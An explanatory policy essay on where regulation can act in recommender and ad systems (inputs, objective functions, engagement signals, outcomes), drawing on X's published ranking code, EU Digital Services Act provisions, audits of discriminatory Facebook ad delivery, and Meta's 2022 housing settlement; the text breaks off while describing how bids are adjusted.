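# What to regulate in recommender systems: inputs, objective functions or engagement signals

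## How feeds and ads are ranked, and where a rule can apply

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a stock too large to look through. Social media feeds, video suggestions, shopping results and online advertising all depend on such systems, which select much of what people see online. *The Soap Box as a Black Box* (Leerssen, 2020) cites a statement by YouTube that 70% of viewing on its site comes through recommendations.

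Commercial feeds usually rank posts by expected engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, comments and viewing time that a post is likely to draw from a particular user. Platforms sell advertisers access to that attention. Critics blame engagement ranking for a range of harms, and lawmakers have started to respond. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) summarises the duties that the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. They must also offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

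A rule can take hold at four points:

- It can restrict inputs: any data about a person, item or context that a ranking model reads when it makes a prediction.
- It can set or audit the objective function, the quantity that engineers build a ranking system to make as large as possible.
- It can constrain engagement proxies, the measured behaviours, such as clicks or watch time, that platforms use in place of the value a user gets.
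- It can impose an outcome limit, a rule on measured results, such as who saw an ad, that leaves the method to the platform.

Choosing whether to regulate inputs, objective functions or engagement signals requires some knowledge of how ranking works, because a platform restricted at one step can often restore the old result at another.

### From candidate posts to a finished feed

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023 and has since released newer versions, so its For You feed is a convenient example. Bekavac and Mayer traced a post through the 2025 version.

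When a user opens the feed, X's software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts to rank. Some come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from about 35 other sources, which use models of users' interests and interactions to find posts. One model groups about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. Simple filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts older than 48 hours. A post that never enters this pool cannot be ranked, so a rule that covers only the scoring formula leaves much of the selection unregulated.

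The software then attaches inputs to each candidate, such as the author's verification status and a measure of how well the post matches the user's interests. A machine-learning model uses these inputs to predict the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, including liking, replying and reposting. Engineers train such models on records of past behaviour. Each record pairs the inputs available at the time with a label, the action the user then took, and training adjusts the model until its estimates closely fit the labels.

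The software then turns the separate predictions into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting how users will react from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted for as much as 27 expected likes. The weights X published in August 2026 put a reply at 5.0.

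Weights can also be negative. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user interpreting the public code, reports that by early December 2026 a like carried 0.708 points and a "not interested" click −55.72. That click is an explicit signal because the user states a preference, whereas watch time is an implicit signal because the platform infers the preference from behaviour.

Suppose a user has three candidate posts, and the platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10.

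| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a friend's holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| B, an angry political clip | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68 |
| C, a recipe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 |

B comes first, although the user is more likely to like A. A regulator might cap the weight on comments, but even a large cut can leave the order unchanged. With a comment weight of 1, the scores become 0.11, 0.14 and 0.07, and B still ranks first. It falls behind A only when the weight drops below 0.4. Adding an explicit signal can have a larger effect. If the model gives B a 1% chance of a "not interested" click and the other two posts no chance, a weight of −50 on that action lowers B's original score by 0.50 to 0.18, which puts it just behind A.

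X's 2025 code then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 by default if the viewer does not follow the author, and by another 0.75 if the post is a reply, so a reply from an author the viewer does not follow keeps about 56% of its score. If the viewer did not follow B's author, the first multiplier would lower B's score to 0.51, still far above A's. X can override these defaults in the live system. Further filters can remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has marked as spam, gore, violence or adult content. The software then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules.

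Newer versions keep the same design. In May 2026, X described a system that draws posts from two sources, predicts engagement with one model and combines the predictions using weights. Other companies optimise for other quantities. *AgentX* (2026), for example, describes an industrial recommender whose ranking objective was to raise watch time while keeping measures of user experience stable.

### The ad auction

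Advertising brings in a third party who pays. The advertiser decides who may see an ad, a choice known as ad targeting, and everyone who fits that choice belongs to the eligible audience. The platform then decides who among those people does see it, which is ad delivery. It makes that decision through an auction among the ads competing for a given user's attention. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) sets out Facebook's formula:

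total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted likelihood that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy. A model estimates ad quality by combining user feedback with predictions based on the ad's image and text. Facebook calculates the bid for the advertiser, using the advertiser's budget and stated bidding strategy. The ad with the highest total value wins, and the advertiser pays only the minimum needed to win the slot, as *Close Enough?* (2022) explains.

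Other companies use similar formulas. LinkedIn multiplies the bid per click by the predicted click rate and by 1,000, according to *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025). For search ads, Google's *The ad auction* lists the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page, minimum thresholds and the context of the search as factors.

Ad delivery matters to a regulator because ranking can show an ad to only one sex even when the advertiser targets both. For example, a retailer and a hospital might run ads of equal quality. The retailer bids $5 per click and every user has a 1% chance of clicking, so its bid term is $0.05. The hospital bids $2 per click to advertise a nursing job to both men and women. If the model predicts a click rate of 3% for women and 2% for men, the job ad's bid term is $0.06 for women and $0.04 for men. Women therefore see the job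 ad, while men see the retailer's ad.

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) examined how Facebook's delivery can skew an ad's audience in this way. The model can do this without using anyone's sex as an input. Sex is a protected trait, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on it. Permitted inputs can be stand-in variables for protected traits because they can carry much of the same information, as postcode does for race.

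Ads also complicate any rule on objectives. On Facebook, the advertiser picks from a menu of objectives, such as reach, link clicks or purchases, and the platform looks for users likely to deliver the chosen one. The quantity the system optimizes therefore varies from ad to ad.

### Where each kind of rule applies

The four targets correspond to different places in this process, and an inspector needs different material to check each of them.

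| Target | Place in the process | Example of a rule | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data that the collection and prediction models read | No use of inferred health data | A list of inputs, and tests of which ones change the predictions |
| Objective function | The choice of what the score should represent | A duty to count users' wellbeing as well as revenue | Design documents, the formula, the criteria for approving changes |
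| Engagement proxies | The predicted actions and their weights | A cap on the weight of watch time | Current weights and training labels |
| Outcomes | The finished feed, or the record of who saw an ad | Men and women in the eligible audience must see a job ad at similar rates | Records of exposure, broken down by group |

The rows overlap, and watch time is an example. A record of what a user watched last week is an input. The number of seconds the user spent on each past video is a training label, from which the model learns to predict viewing. Expected watch time is then a term in the score, and so part of the objective function. According to Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, this happens because designers rely on measurable substitutes both for the result they want and for the variables that predict it.

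A law that forbids platforms to "use watch time" could therefore mean several things, so its drafters have to specify which uses of the data it bans. If it bans watch time only as an input, a model can still learn to predict viewing time from other data. If it bans watch time only in the ranking score, the platform can still feed viewing history into a model that predicts likes.

"Objective" can also mean different things. An engineer may mean the training target, which for a prediction model is accuracy. Regulators are usually concerned with the score, because it turns accurate predictions into a preference for one post over another. The score in turn serves the company's commercial purpose, which outsiders can rarely infer from the design. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives, besides giving independent advice, that may guide a platform's recommendations,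 including retaining users, creating space for ads and serving the public interest. It identifies an "inferential gap" between design levers and objectives. For instance, a company might give comments more weight to retain users, to sell ads, or because it sincerely believes conversation is good for people.

### The harms at issue

Debates on ranking repeatedly raise four harms, which arise at different points in the process. Discrimination means that people miss job, home or loan offers, or see worse ones, because of a protected trait. It can result from an advertiser's targeting or from ad delivery, as in the nursing example.

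Compulsive use means people stay longer or return more often than they want to. This harm is at issue in the European Commission's action against TikTok. It depends on the objective and the weights, and on features outside the ranking formula, such as autoplay and notifications.

Repeated exposure to harmful material is a different problem, because the basic formula scores one post at a time. A teenager may be unharmed by one dieting video but harmed by forty in an evening. The fortieth may even score higher than the first if the earlier viewing raised the model's estimate of the teenager's interest. A rule that assesses each post separately will miss this cumulative harm. A limit on repetition, applied during final adjustments or to the finished feed, would target it more directly.

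Divisive content ranks higher when hostility draws reactions and the ranking system gives weight to those reactions. Li and Gao cite an audit by Milli and colleagues (2025), which found that X's timeline amplified divisive content that users said they did not want. Some critiques of engagement ranking have much firmer empirical support than others, as Leerssen noted in 2020, so a regulator should ask for evidence on the particular harm that a rule names.

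### What a focus on the algorithm leaves out

Leerssen argued in *Algorithm Centrism in the DSA's Regulation of Recommender Systems* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that regulators had focused on the ranking formula and neglected what goes into it and what comes out. Users upload the posts, choose whom to follow and provide the reactions that the models learn from. The feed then shapes users' habits, which produce the next round of data. Under these conditions, even a simple reverse-chronological feed can behave unpredictably, and engineers who run a complex one struggle to foresee the full effect of their choices.

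Each user also sees only their own feed, so nobody outside the company can tell what the system shows the public as a whole.

Critics attacked Facebook for giving "angry" reactions more weight than likes. Leerssen pointed out that Facebook had first decided to offer an angry button at all, and that a debate about weights takes this decision for granted. The essay advised making recommendations visible before trying to explain them and, for the time being, holding platforms responsible for results across the whole system.

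That is a strong case for measuring outcomes but a weaker one for leaving the formula alone, since a platform can learn a lot about a single change by testing it on some users and not others. *AgentX* uses such tests to judge revisions to a ranking score. They are better at catching immediate effects than slow shifts in habits or in what people choose to post. However, if users help to produce the results, an outcome limit makes a platform answer for behaviour it only partly controls, and the limit has to allow for that.

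### Five tests for any rule

A regulator can compare the possible targets by asking the same five questions of each.

#### Effect on the harm

A rule may change a number associated with a harm without reducing the harm itself. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranking using posts about the 2024 US election, and compared posts that linked to low-credibility sites with posts that linked to mainstream news. Changing the ranking weights did little to reduce the relative spread of the low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better.

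The remedy, though, relies on replies being a sign of thought. In the three-post example it would help B, the angry clip, because B attracts comments. A measure that works against unreliable sources in a simulation may do nothing about divisiveness on a live platform.

#### Room for substitution

The platform may be able to reach the same result by a permitted route. If a law forbade any weight on comments, the platform could instead predict whether a user will open the comment thread. If the probabilities are 0.03 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.03 for C, a weight of 4 gives scores of 0.22, 0.68 and 0.18, which restores the old order.

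X's code contains a real case of an influence moving from one part of a ranking system to another, although no rule prompted the move. In 2023 the software multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these multipliers no longer ran in the 2025 version, but that verification status was still an input to the prediction model, with an effect that outsiders could not measure. A ban on paid multipliers would not have covered this use of verification status.

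#### Ease of checking

Published code shows only part of how a feed is ranked. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's 2025 code depended on something the company had not released, including the ranking model and the live values of 30 weights. The code could label each post by political leaning. Nothing in the release used that label for ranking, but the release could not show whether unpublished systems did.

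X has since filled some gaps. Its August 2026 release included the parameters that weight different signals, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. Training labels are harder to determine. The January 2026 version left unclear which user interactions the model was trained on, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

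Weights also go out of date quickly, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warned after the first release. By Mick's count, the penalty for "not interested" changed four times between August and early December 2026. *AgentX* describes AI agents that propose, write and test changes to a ranking score, which could make revisions even more frequent. An annual inspection of the formula would miss most of these changes.

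#### Cost to users and firms

Ranking is useful. Hildebrandt, who criticises its commercial incentives, accepts that people and organisations could not cope with the volume of information online without recommender systems. A rule that makes feeds less relevant makes them less useful to users, and one that lowers advertising income may threaten services that people now get for free.

Firms hold most of the evidence on these costs and have reason to stress them. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, recall that Meta said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them. The company then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced nearly all the US states' attorneys general. The agreement is a reason to ask for measurements before accepting a firm's claim that a change would break its product, though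 it does not prove that the changes cost Meta little.

#### Legal durability

A rule may not survive a challenge in court. Ranking resembles an editor's choice of what to put on the front page, a comparison Leerssen drew in 2020, and this gives platforms a free-speech argument against some rules. Platforms also oppose disclosure rules by claiming trade secrecy.

Vague drafting can also weaken a rule. In the 2022 essay, Leerssen gives the example of a duty to notify users of any "demotion" of their posts. A moderator who halves the reach of one account has plainly demoted it, but it is much less clear whether lowering every post that contains a certain phrase or link is demotion or ordinary ranking. To decide, a court would first have to define normal treatment.

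## Barring protected traits from ad targeting

The simplest rule against discriminatory advertising forbids the use of a protected trait to decide who sees an ad. The EU has such a ban for some traits, and in 2019 Facebook accepted another for housing, job and credit ads in the United States. A trait can influence an ad's audience at three places, and a ban that covers one may miss the others:

- The advertiser's options: the menu of ages, places and interests on offer, and any list of people that the advertiser uploads.
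- The platform's lookalike tool, which takes such a list and finds other users who resemble the people on it.
- The delivery model, whose predictions help to decide the ad auction.

Targeting options can let advertisers openly exclude people. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", as Ali and colleagues recount in *Discrimination through optimization*. A ban on the trait removes that option, but its effect on the other two places is much harder to establish.

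### The Digital Services Act's two bans

Article 26(3) of the DSA bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses "special categories of personal data". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lists these categories: data revealing a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the article does not stop an employer from aiming a job ad at men under 40, though other laws may.

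The GDPR already required a user's explicit consent for targeting with such data. The DSA is stricter because consent cannot lift its ban, as Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *The EU Digital Services Act*. According to Pinsent Masons' *'Rigid' guidelines impact online platform advertising*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes the same view in its guidelines.

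The word "profiling" narrows the ban, because profiling requires the platform to evaluate something about the user. If a user declares that he is gay, a company that targets him based on that statement has arguably evaluated nothing, although the GDPR's consent rule still applies. The ban also doesn't cover contextual ads, which depend on the page rather than the reader, so a seller of weight-loss pills may still advertise beside an article on eating disorders.

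The word "using" could greatly widen the ban. Suppose a social network records that someone often visits a page of kosher recipes, which suggests the person is Jewish. On a narrow reading, the network breaks the rule only if it lets advertisers target Jewish users. On a broad reading, it also breaks the rule by offering advertisers the same person under the heading "recipes", because it has used data that point to a religion. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius find the broad reading more convincing. The DSA's preamble tells platforms not to use sensitive data for profiled ads, "including" through categories built on such data, and that word would be pointless if the ban covered only those categories. The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted sensitive data broadly, for example by treating an online order for a medicine as health data.

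The article covers little more than the advertiser's options if read narrowly, but on a broad reading it also covers a delivery model that learns from visits to the recipe page, and perhaps a large part of behavioural advertising. It is harder to say whether it covers the use of a postcode where most residents share an ethnicity. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius ask regulators to clarify the article's exact scope.

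Outside groups have used the article to challenge targeting options. In 2024 campaign groups complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target people indirectly by sensitive data. LinkedIn withdrew the option after the European Commission asked it for information, though EUbusiness noted that advertisers can still target people there by other personal data. In July 2025 nine organisations complained about X. AI Forensics' *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025) alleges that major brands and public and financial institutions targeted users by what appeared to be political opinions and other sensitive data.

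The nine groups found their evidence in X's ad repository. Article 39 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), requires the largest platforms to keep a public record of every ad, including the main parameters that the advertiser used to target or exclude groups. The record does not have to show the sex or ethnicity of the people who saw the ad, so it reveals an advertiser's choices but not skewed delivery.

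The DSA's official auditors have also looked mainly at advertisers. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), YouTube's auditors relied on an "allow list" of targeting parameters that contained no sensitive categories. Meta's auditor, EY, pointed to contracts that make advertisers responsible for the data in their campaigns. Neither check can show whether a delivery model has inferred a sensitive trait from harmless-looking data.

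Article 28(2) bars platforms from showing a minor ads based on profiling with any of the minor's personal data, sensitive or not, if they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The DSA does not oblige platforms to collect more data to find out. A draft of January 2022 would also have banned techniques that "reveal or infer" minors' data, according to Bird & Bird's *DSA*. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that, under the final text, a platform may probably still show horse-related ads to a 12-year-old who has written on her page that she likes horses.

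In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's compliance in December 2025. They ran automated accounts in pairs, one registered as aged 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21, and each pair shared one interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). For ten days each account spent an hour a day on TikTok, liking and saving videos on its topic and skipping the rest. A model then sorted the 7,095 videos by type of advertising.

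TikTok showed the minors' accounts 28 ads bought through its ad system, and only 4 matched the account's interest, which is consistent with the ban. It also showed them 223 unlabelled promotional posts, such as influencers' paid endorsements, and 204 of those matched. The DSA counts a post as an ad only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so Article 28(2) does not apply to these posts.

The contrast slightly overstates the failure, because the accounts kept engaging with videos on a single topic, and the ordinary feed would recommend a gaming clip to a gaming fan whether or not it carried a discount code. The study also covered just three pairs of accounts in one country. Even so, a ban that depends on who receives the payment does not cover most of the commercial material in these feeds. In September 2026, the Commission proposed further protection for children in the KIDS Act. *Where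 Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes the act as a standalone regulation, not a revision of the DSA.

### How permitted data stand in for a trait

Suppose there are 1,000 people, 500 in group X and 500 in group Y, and one postcode is home to 400 members of X and 100 members of Y. If the software uses only the postcode to target an ad, and shows it to everyone who lives there and nobody else, the ad reaches 80% of X and 20% of Y, and 80% of the people who see it belong to X.

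A model trained on clicks will learn to favour the residents of a postcode if they clicked on similar ads in the past, so ad delivery can discriminate even when nobody selects the postcode.

Banning postcodes as well would help less than one might expect. Suppose 90% of the postcode's residents and 10% of everyone else follow a local supermarket's page, and these rates are the same for both groups. An ad shown to the page's followers reaches 370 members of X and 130 of Y, so its audience is still 74% X. Large ad systems can use hundreds or thousands of inputs, and several weak ones can combine into a strong stand-in for a protected trait, as Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*.

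### Facebook's lookalike tool without the traits

A lawsuit let those researchers test the problem on a real system. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords exclude protected groups from housing ads. The parties settled in March 2019. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook's lookalike tool could no longer use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or the "interested in" profile field. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook called the modified version Special Ad Audiences.

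Sapiezynski and colleagues compared it with the unmodified tool, Lookalike Audiences. They drew lists of 10,000 people from New York's voter records, with a known share of men in each, and had both tools build an audience of 1% of Facebook's US users from each list. They showed the audiences the same bland ad for Google's search engine and took the viewers' sex from Facebook's statistics.

Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers measured race another way. They built audiences from lists of 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, then estimated what share of two much larger lists, one of Black people and one of white people, each audience contained.

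| List given to the tool | What the researchers measured | Lookalike Audiences | Special Ad Audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women among those who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Men only | Men among those who saw the ad | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of the large Black list included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Black voters | Share of the large white list included | 16.0% | 12.3% |
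| White voters | Share of the large Black list included | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| White voters | Share of the large white list included | 42.0% | 35.8% |

Removing sex as an input lowered the share of women in the first audience by only five percentage points. Results for age were similarly close. The figures on race are weaker evidence, because the researchers could not tell the race of most people in these audiences, who were on neither of the large lists.

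They also simulated an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They matched about 11,000 Facebook employees through company email addresses, built a Special Ad Audience from them and advertised jobs to it. The people who saw the ad were 88% male, compared with 54% when the same ad was shown to an audience built from random users. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first group and 15% of the second.

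The researchers stressed that Facebook had not broken the settlement. Part of the skew comes from the purpose of a lookalike tool, which is to find people similar to those on a list the advertiser uploads. If the list is all men, the tool can still favour men without using the gender field, because men's and women's online behaviour differs in many ways. A rule that only deletes fields does not change the skewed list the advertiser uploads.

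### Skewed delivery from neutral targeting

An advertiser can avoid lookalike tools, choose a mixed audience and still reach mostly one group. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to measure this effect. They advertised eleven kinds of job, from doctor to taxi driver, with five images for each. All the ads ran at the same time, with the same bidding strategy and target audience.

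The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the ads for janitor jobs reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In a similar test with housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to 72%, depending on the type of property and its implied price.

The researchers used region as a stand-in for race. They targeted white voters from one set of North Carolina regions and Black voters from another, so Facebook's figures for each region showed roughly how many people of each race had seen an ad. About 10% of deliveries fell outside those regions.

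Further tests pointed to two causes. One was Facebook's prediction of who would respond. The researchers took pictures stereotypically of interest to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the ads were targeted at all US users, the audience was still about 60% men for the "male" squares and about 45% men for the "female" ones. Since users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, Facebook's software had very probably classified the images and steered the ads accordingly.

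The other cause was price. The researchers kept the ad and target audience constant and varied the daily budget from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. Removing every proxy variable from the delivery model would not eliminate this effect.

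The researchers ran their own ads, so the results cannot show how all job ads behave. A skewed audience is also not always illegal. But the experiment isolates the platform's contribution well because the ads faced the same competition for the same people. It also suggests that limits on targeting can give delivery more influence, because an advertiser who may not narrow the audience leaves more of the choice to the platform. Sapiezynski and colleagues later observed both tools working together. They ran ads to a Special Ad Audience that they expected to be roughly balanced, but the people reached by an ad for artificial intelligence jobs were 66% men, and those reached by an ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women.

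More recent audits support the main finding. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran pairs of identical ads on Meta's platforms with and without the correction Meta introduced after a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Delivery of housing ads was more skewed without the correction, so the underlying problem had persisted.

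Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found skew on Google Search as well. They worked with a US state agency that advertised a website for small businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, its ads went disproportionately to users whom Google labelled male. This evidence is less conclusive than the Facebook experiments because the agency compared its audience with the state's population. Search ads reach only people who search for certain terms, and more men than women may have searched for business advice.

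### What an input ban achieves

The argument for input bans is strongest when advertisers exclude people deliberately. A landlord who wants to hide a flat from Black users can no longer do so by selecting race directly. The landlord could still use interests, locations or uploaded lists, which can all correlate with race, but these workarounds take more effort, and under the DSA some of them leave a trace in the ad repository.

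A ban also protects privacy, which an outcome limit does not. If an advertiser targets people with a particular illness, anyone who clicks reveals to the advertiser that they probably have it. This harm occurs whether or not some other group missed the ad.

A legislator can state an input ban in one sentence, without defining a fair audience or setting a permitted gap between groups. Compliance is also easy to check for the targeting options offered to advertisers, because an inspector can read the list. Extending the ban to the delivery model is harder, because someone has to decide which of thousands of inputs reveal too much about protected traits.

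A blunt ban on targeting ads by protected traits can also prevent advertisers from correcting a skewed audience. Corpus and Koenecke reduced the skew in the state agency's campaign by splitting its budget among separate campaigns. Some targeted users whom Google had labelled male or female, and the method also provided for unlabelled users. This cost more than ignoring gender but less than finer targeting. An employer could not copy the method, because US platforms do not allow demographic targeting for job, housing or credit ads. This restriction stops employers from using targeting to exclude women, but also from paying extra to reach them.

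### Measuring disparity without the trait

A company that deletes a trait from its records also loses the ability to check whether it treats groups equally. In the postcode example, it would know that 500 people saw the ad, but neither the company nor a regulator relying on its data could work out that the ad reached 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

Supporters of input bans can reply that a company may estimate traits only for audits and keep the estimates away from the software that selects ads. Meta's correction works roughly this way, according to Imana and colleagues. Meta takes gender from users' own statements and estimates race from surname and zip code, assigning each person a probability of belonging to each group. It uses these figures to measure the ad's overall audience. The model that adjusts bids receives the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, but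 no individual's race or gender.

The separation is only partial, because the bidding model can move an ad towards an under-served group only if its summary of the viewer contains some information about group membership. The correction therefore depends on proxies for group membership, and a rule that removed them all would disable the correction.

Estimates can also miss real exclusion. Suppose an auditor knows only where people live, and counts each resident of the mostly-X postcode as 0.8 of a member of X and 0.2 of a member of Y. For the ad shown to the whole postcode, this gives 400 and 100, which is right. But if the ad goes only to the 400 members of X who live there, the auditor still counts 320 members of X and 80 of Y, although nobody in Y saw it. Using surnames as well would improve the estimate, but the auditor still couldn't detect unequal treatment of people with the same surname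 and postcode.

Meta's measure of gender skew ignores views by users of unknown gender, and Google also has an "unknown" category alongside male and female. Corpus and Koenecke warn that these unknown users are more likely to be poor, because poor people leave fewer traces online, or to be non-binary. They cite earlier studies in which data brokers' demographic labels were less accurate than a coin flip, so buying the missing labels may not help. Voter records are more reliable, but few places publish them with race included.

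Auditing ads also intrudes on privacy, because a company has to guess the sensitive traits of millions of people, which the ban was partly meant to prevent. In the EU, Article 26(3) restricts showing ads and does not mention measurement, but the GDPR's limits on sensitive data would still apply to the audit. If the company then used the results to steer ad delivery, as Meta does, a broad reading of "using" might prohibit that too.

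Audit-only estimates can still detect large gaps between large groups, such as those in the Facebook job ads, but they are a poor basis for judging small differences or small minorities. A regulator who bans protected traits as inputs should include an exception for measurement in the same rule. The exception could allow a separate team to hold estimated traits, restrict that team to publishing totals, set a date for deletion, and forbid anyone to use a person's estimate to select or price an ad. If the regulator also wants the platform to correct the gaps it finds, the rule must specify whether the platform may use the audit totals to adjust ad delivery.

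## Limiting unequal ad delivery: the Meta housing settlement

By 2022 Facebook had removed protected traits from the targeting options it gave housing advertisers, but its delivery system could still show their ads to a skewed audience. On 21 June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over both targeting and delivery, and the two sides filed a settlement the same day. The settlement led to a limit on the gap between the audience eligible to see a housing ad and the audience that saw it, and left Meta to work out how to meet it. The settlement is the main practical test so far of an outcome limit on advertising.

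### What the government alleged

The department relied on the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing ads by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. The case grew out of a complaint a US housing official filed in 2018. It was the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*.

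The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarises the allegations that Meta encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected traits, that its lookalike tool relied partly on those traits to find audiences, and that its delivery models relied partly on them to decide who in an eligible audience received a housing ad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the last allegation was that Meta fed data related to users' sex and race into the models that predict which ad is relevant to whom, and that these predictions made the actual audience differ from the eligible one.

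Meta denied all wrongdoing and no court ruled on the allegations, so the case does not establish that skewed delivery breaks the act.

### What Meta agreed to

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to keep the targeting limits it had accepted in 2019. Meta also had to give the government 30 days to object before adding a targeting option for housing ads, and to stop using Special Ad Audiences, its modified lookalike tool, for such ads by the end of 2022. The agreement's definition of housing ads included ads for mortgages, homeowner's insurance and appraisals. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act.

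Under a new duty on ad delivery, Meta promised to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), software that would reduce differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who actually saw it. The duty did not cover religion, disability or family status, so Meta's system could still show an ad for a flat disproportionately to people without children without breaching it.

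The agreement contained no numerical target at first. The parties had until mid-December 2022 to negotiate one, and if they failed, the settlement would lapse and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions. In the meantime, Meta had to brief the government every month on how the system performed in tests. This let the parties choose targets they knew Meta could reach, but it probably also tied the targets to the performance of Meta's chosen design.

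Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against Facebook, told ProPublica that earlier negotiations had failed to hold the company to account for algorithmic bias. He thought the settlement proved that removing such bias had always been feasible and that only the will to do it had been lacking.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system applies to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing. Meta also checks for unlabelled housing ads and refuses to run them without the label. Once an ad has reached enough people, the software estimates the makeup of that group, compares it with the makeup of the eligible audience and adjusts the ad's bids. It repeats this throughout the campaign.

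#### Estimating race and ethnicity

Meta's estimates of race from surname and zip code come from a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which draws on US census figures:

probability of a group, given surname and area ∝ share of the surname's holders in that group × probability that a member of the group lives in that area

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live in the user's area. Multiplying each share by its relative likelihood gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the user is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or 73%. Meta assigns a user to one of four groups (African American, Hispanic, white or other) if the probability for that group is above 50%. It then adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called differential privacy,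 so that nobody can work out one person's estimated race from the totals.

#### Comparing the two audiences

For this purpose, the eligible audience includes only people who have seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The system weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time. If an eligible audience contains 500 women who each saw 60 ads and 500 men who each saw 40, women account for 30,000 of the 50,000 ad views, so the baseline is 60% women even though half the people are men.

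The system compares this baseline with the ad's own impressions, meaning the number of times the ad appeared on someone's screen:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of the baseline − group's share of the ad's impressions|

If the baseline is 50% men and 50% women, and 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the baseline.

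The same 10% variance can be far more serious for a small group. Suppose Black users make up 12% of the baseline and receive 2% of an ad's impressions, while every other group receives slightly more than its share. The variance is again 10%, but Black users have lost five-sixths of their expected share. A regulator who wants to protect small minorities would also need to limit each group's proportional loss.

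#### Adjusting the bids

When the variance is too high, in each later auction a machine-learning model raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for the person about to see an ad.

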